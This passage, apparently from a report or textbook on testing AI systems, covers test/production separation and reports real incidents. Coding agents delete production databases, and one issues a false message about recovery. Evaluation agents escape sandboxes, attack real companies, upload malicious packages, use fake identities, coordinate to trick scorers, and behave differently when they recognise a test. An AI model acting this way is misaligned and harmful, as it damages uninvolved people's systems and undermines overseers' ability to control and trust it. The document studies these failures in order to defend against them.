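Converting a trained model for deployment removes parts that only training needs and changes the file format. Engineers often compress the model as well, by storing its numbers less precisely, removing connections that contribute little, or training a smaller model to imitate it. For example, storing a distance of up to 100 metres in eight bits allows only 256 values, about 0.4 metres apart. In a neural network, this rounding affects thousands of internal numbers, and the errors can add up. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* described rerunning simulation tests after such changes.

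Overall accuracy can hide the effect of compressing a model. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases both before and after compression. The compressed version may still have fixed 20 errors and introduced 20 new ones, and the new errors could all involve pedestrians at night. The team should therefore compare the two versions case by case.

A model's output must arrive on time as well as be correct. At 30 miles per hour, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.3 metres to a vehicle's stopping distance. If other programs on the same computer sometimes hold up the model, the average delay is a poor guide, and engineers need to know the longest delay that can occur. This is hard to establish for graphics processors, which run many neural networks. EASA says its existing guidance on aircraft hardware doesn't account for these processors' complex interference and unpredictable timing,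 and that they will need their own guidance.

The researchers deliberately excluded this source of error from the model-car study. To keep the comparison fair, they ran the driving software on the same desktop workstation in every environment, even when the real car was driving. The close match they found between mixed reality and real driving therefore provides no evidence about a car that has to rely on its own small computer.

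Three objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper deal with these differences:

- **IMP-06** requires the applicant to verify that no conversion or compression has harmed the properties the model is supposed to have. The applicant has to list those properties first and set tolerances for differences in output.
- **IMP-07** requires the applicant to identify how the training computer's hardware and software differ from those used to verify the converted model, and to assess the possible effects. Even a different mathematical library counts. The objective falls away if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.
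- **IMP-11** requires tests of the converted model against its requirements after engineers have built it into the learned component.

For IMP-11, EASA expects at least two test environments: one where the component runs on the target platform, and one where it runs inside its subsystem, with representative connections to other subsystems and to the sensors that feed it directly. For the landing camera, the first test could send stored runway images to the aircraft's computer, which would reveal slow or altered calculations. The second would connect the camera itself, and could reveal images that arrive late or in a format the model doesn't expect. If a team ran only the second test, it would have more trouble telling whether a wrong answer came from the camera or the computer.

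All these results apply to the item on the test bench, which may differ from the one the manufacturer will sell. Aviation has a separate check for this. Under point 21.A.33 of the European aircraft certification rules, an applicant must verify before each certification test that the test article adequately matches the proposed design in its parts, materials and manufacture, and that the measuring equipment is suitable and calibrated. The applicant then signs a statement of conformity, which lists any differences and explains why they won't affect the result. American rules also forbid changes to the article between the conformity check and the official test, unless the FAA authorises them.

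For a learned component, the statement would have to cover more than the physical parts. EASA wants applicants to keep the data sets behind the final model, and the tools that transformed the data, under the same version control as the rest of the design. A team can identify the model file by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one bit changes. If the file used on the test bench has the same hash as the file awaiting approval, the two files are the same. The team still has to check the processor, the software libraries, and the camera's lens and mounting, because the same file can give different answers when any of them changes.

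## Separating the test environment from production

A team that copies production to make its tests realistic may also copy the connections that let a test do harm. If the staging environment for the hospital alarm contains the live paging address, every test alert pages a nurse. The alarm in the earlier example raises about 2,920 alerts a year, so a tester who replays a year of records in ten minutes would send nearly five pages a second to nurses who are caring for patients.

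Test material that enters production can also cause harm. Suppose testers add a setting that stops the alarm from paging anyone, and it is still on when the hospital releases the software. The alarm would compute correct scores, but no nurse would receive them. Staff would probably notice a flood of pages within a minute, but they could mistake a muted alarm for a period when no patient needed help.

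### What to separate

| What to separate | How | What the separation prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Different databases, with fictitious patients in the test one | A test that alters or deletes real records, or a fictitious patient on a real ward list |
| Credentials (passwords and access tokens) | Credentials that only test systems accept | A test program logging in to a live system |
| Network routes | A network that refuses every connection except those to listed test machines | A wrong address in a settings file leading to a live server |
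| Accounts | Different cloud and administrator accounts | One mistaken command affecting both environments |
| Actuators (motors, valves, brakes) | A disconnected control line or power supply | A test command moving a robot arm or starting a drug pump |
| Payment channels | The payment provider's test mode | Real charges and orders |
| Messaging channels | A stand-in that records messages without delivering them | Pages, texts and emails to staff or patients |

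Several of these safeguards overlap, so one can work when another fails. If a settings file contains the address of the live database by mistake, the network should block the connection, and if it doesn't, the database should reject the password. But someone who copies the whole production settings file copies both the address and the password, so the two safeguards can fail at once. The network block therefore belongs where the test team can't overwrite it by copying files.

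### What the standards require

Control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security, requires organisations to separate and secure their development, test and production environments, according to Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.31 Separation of Development, Test and Production Environments* reports that the companion guidance in ISO 27002 is more specific, calling for separate physical or virtual domains. ISMS.online adds that controls 8.31 and 8.33 together cover the use of production data in tests.

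*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is used by American federal agencies. Its control CM-4(1) calls for organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment before putting them into operation. The separation can be physical, with different machines, or logical, with software keeping the environments apart on shared machines. An organisation that chooses logical separation has to decide how strong the mechanism must be. With either kind of separation, tests must not affect live operations, and live information must not leak into the test environment.

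A team needs other controls from the catalogue to keep test material out of production, because CM-4(1) doesn't do this. CM-5(4) requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to the components the organisation selects. CM-5(5) limits who can make changes in production. CM-7(5) allows only listed software to run, and NIST suggests checking that software by digital signature or hash. CM-4(2) requires a check after a change that the affected security and privacy controls still work.

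Another NIST control, SA-3(2), requires an organisation to approve and document any use of live data in test environments, and to protect those environments as strictly as the data require. A hospital that copies 14,400 real admission records into staging therefore has to protect staging as strictly as its main records system.

Some public bodies set rules that an inspector can check quickly. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, which applies to the US state's agencies, requires different passwords for test and production. It also bars developers from production or limits them to troubleshooting, with all their activity recorded.

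These rules cover information security. A test that moves a robot arm poses a different kind of hazard, which the team has to find in its hazard analysis. In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA also expects medical device manufacturers to validate the software they use to build and check a device, and to test the device as installed at the user's site. For the alarm, this software would include the stand-in for the paging system. If the stand-in lost one message in ten, the team would undercount false alerts.

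### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The program had no learned component and the harm was financial, but this is one of the best-documented cases of unintended code running in production, thanks to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

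The servers ran a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The failure took nine years to develop:

- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the production servers.
- **2005:** Engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. They didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself.
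- **From 27 July 2012:** Knight installed code for a new stock exchange programme, a few servers at a time. The new code reused the flag (an on/off marker in an order) that had once activated Power Peg. One server kept the old code, and nobody checked the technician's work.
- **1 August, 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
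- **After 9:30 a.m.:** Orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which sent orders to the exchanges without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. That activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Comparing the software on all eight servers would have revealed the fault in advance. More testing of the new code would not have helped, because the new code worked. The gradual installation didn't help either, because the exchange programme that used the flag only started on 1 August.

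An automatic limit could have contained the failure. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so the account would have exceeded its limit almost at once. Knight also had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

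Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because of test data ten months earlier. After a weekend disaster recovery exercise in October 2011, a trading desk kept using the test data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and put limits on the one system involved. The SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

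The SEC fined Knight $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Its order is good evidence of which safeguards were missing, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It is weaker evidence of why people acted as they did. The engineering blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) argues that nobody should use the order as a post-mortem. The SEC was looking for breaches of a rule, while an engineer would also want to know why one server was easy to miss and why removing the new code seemed sensible at the time.

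### The Replit deletion, 2025

Replit sells a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs for its user. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, a community for software businesses he founded. On the ninth day the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but this did not remove the agent's permission to delete the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit also used the same database for preview, testing and production, although Lemkin believed that the preview he was working on had its own.

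The agent then generated a false message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Fortune (2025) and SaaStr both repeat the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The evidence that development and production shared a database is much stronger, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and said that this should never be possible.

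Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases, and restricted the agent to the development one by default. According to Replit's documentation, a program now finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which has different values in development and production, so the same program can run unchanged in both. However, one wrong value would connect a test to live data unless the credentials or the network also prevented it.

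### A staging task that deleted live data, 2026

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a staging environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the production database during a routine task in staging. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

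The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential that didn't match, so it looked for another and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't realised it could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

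When Crane wrote, nobody knew whether the data could be recovered, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the database. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process made it easy to create one with full access. Both companies have a reputation to protect, but they agree that the token worked on production and that Railway's programming interface deleted the volume at once, although its website delayed the same action by 48 hours. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface.

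Programs in an environment named "staging" still reached production. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 another agent, Claude Opus 5, destroyed a database after confusing production with a test environment, and that backups restored only part of the data. These individual reports can't show how often agents do this, but they do show that withholding production credentials protects more reliably than written instructions, which an agent can fail to follow.

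### Promoting one identical build

A build is the finished package that a team installs, and promotion means moving it to the next environment. For the deterioration alarm, the build would contain the program, the model file, the software libraries and the alert thresholds. If the team rebuilds the package for production, it may pick up a newer library, and the staging results then describe a different system. A safer procedure is this:

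1. The team makes the build once, computes its hash and signs it.
2. Testers run that build in staging and record the hash with their results.
3. A second qualified person checks the results and approves the same hash for release.
4. Each production machine refuses any build without a valid signature.
5. After installation, someone compares the hash on every machine with the approved one.

For the last step, the list of machines has to come from an independent inventory. If a technician forgets one of eight servers, a check based on the technician's own list will find seven correct servers and pass.

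Addresses and passwords have to differ between environments, so they stay outside the build in a short file that a second person reviews. Alert thresholds belong inside the build, because changing one alters how many patients the alarm misses. Code that exists only for testing should not be in the build, because a matching hash can't protect against dormant code in the approved package.

The team also has to test going back to the previous version. Knight made its failure worse by going back, because the old software was no longer safe with the new orders. An older version of the alarm might misread laboratory results if the hospital had since changed their format.

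### A checklist and its evidence

An inspector can ask for proof of each separation instead of a diagram that shows it:

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Outward connections fail | A log of attempts to reach each production address from the test environment, all refused, and one permitted connection that succeeds |
| Credentials work only in test | Production's refusal of each test credential, and a search of the test machines that finds no production credential |
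| Dummy data carry a mark | A reserved range of patient numbers that production rejects |
| The environment has a named owner | A signed, dated record with the name of the owner and a deputy |
| Any contact with production raises an alarm | A record of a deliberate attempt, showing who responded and how quickly |
| The halt works | The time from the order to stop until the last action, measured in a drill |
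| One identical build moves forward | Two people's signed approval, and a matching hash from every production machine |

The permitted connection in the first row confirms that the tester's own network connection works. Without this check, an unplugged cable could make every attempt fail and the environment look sealed. The attempts must also be harmless. A tester can try to log in to the live database and expect a refusal, but should not try to delete a record to see whether the deletion fails.

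The alarm for contact between the test environment and production has to reach someone whose job is to respond. At Knight Capital, 97 emails went to a group of staff and nobody acted on them. The team should repeat the checks whenever it changes the network, the credentials or the test tools, because any of these changes can open a new route into production.

How a halt should work depends on the system. A hospital can switch off the deterioration alarm and go back to nurses' ordinary checks, provided it tells the nurses. An aircraft's flight controls can't be switched off in flight, so the halt has to hand control to a simpler system, and the drill has to test the handover.

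### What separation costs in realism

Each connection that a team removes leaves some faults that the test can't detect. For example, a stand-in for the paging system that accepts every message won't reveal that the real one cuts messages off after 160 characters. Fictitious patients tend to have complete records and vital signs that arrive on time, so tests that use them can miss faults caused by missing or late data. Microsoft recommends load testing, which checks how a system copes with heavy use, in a production-like staging environment. If staging has a tenth of production's computing power, the test gives little indication of how the system will perform during the busiest hour on the wards.

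The team can recover some realism without restoring the dangerous connections. It can copy real records and shift all of a patient's dates by the same whole number of weeks, which preserves the intervals between events, the time of day and the day of the week. These records may still identify someone, so they need the same protection as the originals. The team can also program the stand-in to delay or reject some messages, but this covers only the faults that somebody thought of. It can find other faults by letting staging send messages to only one real pager, carried by a tester.

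Reading from production is usually less dangerous than writing to it. A one-way link can deliver the hospital's live message feed to the test environment and block all traffic back. The alarm is then tested on real delays and gaps but can't page anyone or alter a record. The link still needs a limit on how much it reads, because a test that overloads the live records system could slow it down for the whole hospital.

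## Tests of AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

Before releasing an AI agent, developers test how well it can attack computers by having it attack simulated networks. In 2026, agents in several of these tests broke into production systems whose owners had no part in the test. A one-way network link can contain a hospital alarm because the alarm sends only the kinds of message its programmers wrote, but AI agents, such as the coding agents that deleted live databases, can try anything their tools allow.

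Most of the tests used a format called capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a machine in a made-up network and instructs the agent to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with attacks, because they want to measure what the underlying model can do. The test environment is then the main safeguard. It failed in a different way in each of the three best-documented cases:

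| | Anthropic | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | No direct access, but agents found a way out | Open by design |
| Scale | Seven runs | About 700 agents in one attack | 10 of 122 runs |
| Time before the tester noticed | Up to seven months | 12 days | Up to three days |
| Known effects | Intrusions into several organisations, with data copied and deleted at one | Intrusion into Hugging Face, with private code copied | No harm found |

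### Anthropic's tests with an outside evaluator

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a search of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but many of those may have had no working connection, so six in 141,006 is not a failure rate.

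All three incidents happened in environments supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about. It doesn't say how much each company was to blame, so it is unclear who should have closed the connection. Nobody checked the prompt against the network. Trying to reach an outside address before the first run would have exposed the mistake.

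The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it until July. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to review about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

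Even a reviewer who opened the right transcript might have missed the problem. Simulated networks often contain realistic details, so someone who thought the network was isolated could easily mistake a real company for a simulated one. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing hadn't noticed anything either.

The three models behaved differently as evidence grew that their targets were real. In Claude Opus 4.7's test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

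Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Early in the run, its reasoning described uploading such a package as "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

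The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding that the machine belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise. Anthropic suggested in July that newer models might respond better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. That caution proved justified when researchers later restarted the model from points in the same transcript and it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

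On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

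### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to isolate its test environment from the internet. Agents could use the network only to install software packages, through an internal service that fetched them from outside (OpenAI, 2026). In July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

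OpenAI published a technical report in August that shows how many warnings came first:

- **By 26 May:** Agents in training had reached the internet through the package service. An internal team saw some of this activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity made the service crash. Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the routes they had found.
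- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion. As Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model.
- **20 July:** OpenAI investigated another alert and connected its own agents to the attack.

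Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had people who noticed the activity. But it treated the June alert as something a test could set off and still be allowed to continue. After the crash, it fixed particular flaws, but agents still shared a service that had a route out of the test environment.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack, including some that recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

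Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted information about the automatic scorer, to trick it into passing them. Many of the agents were also trying to get around a check of their methods, though METR understands that OpenAI had never put one in place.

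METR's investigation was independent but narrow. It excluded the incidents in May and OpenAI's response to the attack, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### The AI Security Institute and other cases

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

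In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

A general security system, not one designed to watch the test, flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited the network needed for the solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited network in seven of 10 such runs.

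Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Hexnode, a software vendor, describes a separate OpenAI case in a test by Irregular, where a configuration error had again allowed internet access. METR (2026), however, said in August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

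### Faulty environments and faulty models

In a July post, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the prompt wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and that the models treated real systems as simulated in their reasoning.

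In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It had since restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the original evidence, one piece at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to describe the evidence as coming from a real system.

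Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which discounted evidence that a target was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In simulated copies of the test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

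Some outside commentary focuses more on the testers' role. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four incidents as one problem in the evaluation supply chain, because the same partner built all four environments. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI had accidentally attacked other companies.

Both explanations could be true. Anthropic still maintains that a sealed network would have prevented its incidents, and it would have, but so would a model that stopped. The environment can't easily explain why models in the same test behaved so differently. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. If both models had been equally likely to do so, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the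 runs were independent, which is not quite true because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so a tester has to secure the environment whichever explanation is right. The cause matters more for the release decision, because a fault in the model, unlike one in the test network, will carry over into production.

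There is some evidence that newer models are less prone to this behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that changes in training may explain the improvement. AISI also found less of the behaviour in newer models, but could not rule out that they were cautious because they recognised they were being tested (evaluation awareness).

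Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, under an initial eight-week agreement. METR does not appear to have published any findings on Anthropic's cases yet, so the September assessment remains Anthropic's account of its own models.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one safeguard, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices it now asks of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

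1. Run the test in a sandbox with no internet access, where the only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Before the test, have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions instead of descriptions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access".
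5. Monitor each run live, and end it and alert a person if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

The fourth practice guards against the mistake in Anthropic's own tests. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a statement that there is no internet access becomes false.

Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block an action before it runs caught the incidents reliably. Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A tester should therefore include at least one check that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, such as a rule that ends the run after any connection to an unlisted address.

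OpenAI removed the shared package service from the affected research environment. It now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

These first repairs did not close every route. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

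Stopping the agents within 35 seconds of an order would have been fast enough to matter in July. The Decoder reports that they took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds, so on average they would have taken about three more after the order. However, OpenAI's longest delays came before anyone gave an order. In June, staff saw an alert and let the test continue. A rule that ends a test at the first unexplained outside connection would mean that whoever is on call no longer decides whether to continue.

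### Isolation or controlled internet access

AISI allowed internet access because real attackers can look up known flaws and download tools, so a test without it may understate what an agent can do. A developer who relies on such a test could release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic also wants evaluators to discuss how to weigh this realism against the risk.

Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's agents got out even though they had no direct internet access. But they had to find an unknown flaw first, and their earlier attempts set off alerts that gave OpenAI several chances to stop them. AISI's agents had no barrier to overcome. At the rate AISI observed, Mythos 5 would act outside the test's scope in about 21 of every 100 runs with open internet access. Anyone put at risk would be a stranger who had not agreed to take part.

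Controlled access lies between the two, with agents allowed to reach only listed sites or stored copies of web pages. In May, OpenAI agents that could reach the web only through a controlled cache still used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Teams therefore need to test that a control meant to let agents read the web also stops them from changing anything on it.

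Isolation is the better default for most hacking tests. AISI's agents needed the internet largely to download tools, which a team can install in advance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI's hacking tests no longer give agents open internet access by default, and that staff must now justify each exception.

Some tests need live access, for example to measure how well an agent gathers information about a target online. Anthropic allows tests of its unreleased models only if the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. The team can check this with a halt drill in a sealed copy of the test. If it keeps the test isolated instead, it should treat the measured ability as a minimum and leave a margin in the release condition for what the agent could do online.

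## Making tests of language models resemble real use

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could tell an emissions test from ordinary driving. Laboratories run these tests on rollers, so the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the car follows a published sequence of speeds. According to a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency in September 2015, the software used the steering position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise a test. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

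The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on public roads. Since 2017, the European Union has also required road tests for new car models.

A language model can also behave differently in a test, even if nobody programmed it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment that it is being tested. Developers train models on text that includes discussions of AI tests and on practice tasks that look like tests, so a model may learn that an exam-style question or an unlikely chance to misbehave usually comes from a tester. The model's judgment can be wrong, as when agents in 2026 attacked real companies that they mistook for simulated ones.

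### How often models recognise a test

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the institute found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure. The measure is broad and presumably includes cases in which the model raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real.

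Anthropic's audits use a narrower measure of evaluation awareness. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Other companies' models recognise tests too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness.

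Nobody should rank models by these percentages, because the result depends heavily on the definition. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, in three ways:

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
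| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an evaluation (alignment tests only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or scoring it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows what the model can work out when asked, and the other two show what it brings up unprompted. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misjudged were mostly with users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

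### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A test that a model recognises is misleading only if the model then acts differently. Let w be the share of test runs that the model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others. Then:

measured rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 96% of test runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4%, compared with 10% in real use. If it misbehaves equally often whether or not it believes it is being tested, the measured rate is 10% however many tests it recognises. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance", and criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't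 tell how much to discount the audit's results.

Experiments that change a model's awareness provide better evidence than counts of how often it mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with one line added at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the one change that had looked most telling in earlier research, so the result shows that such an effect exists but not how common it is.

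Researchers have also reduced a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) described an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training. When they suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that recognising the test had improved its behaviour, but doesn't prove it, because the feature may also help the model recognise requests it ought to refuse.

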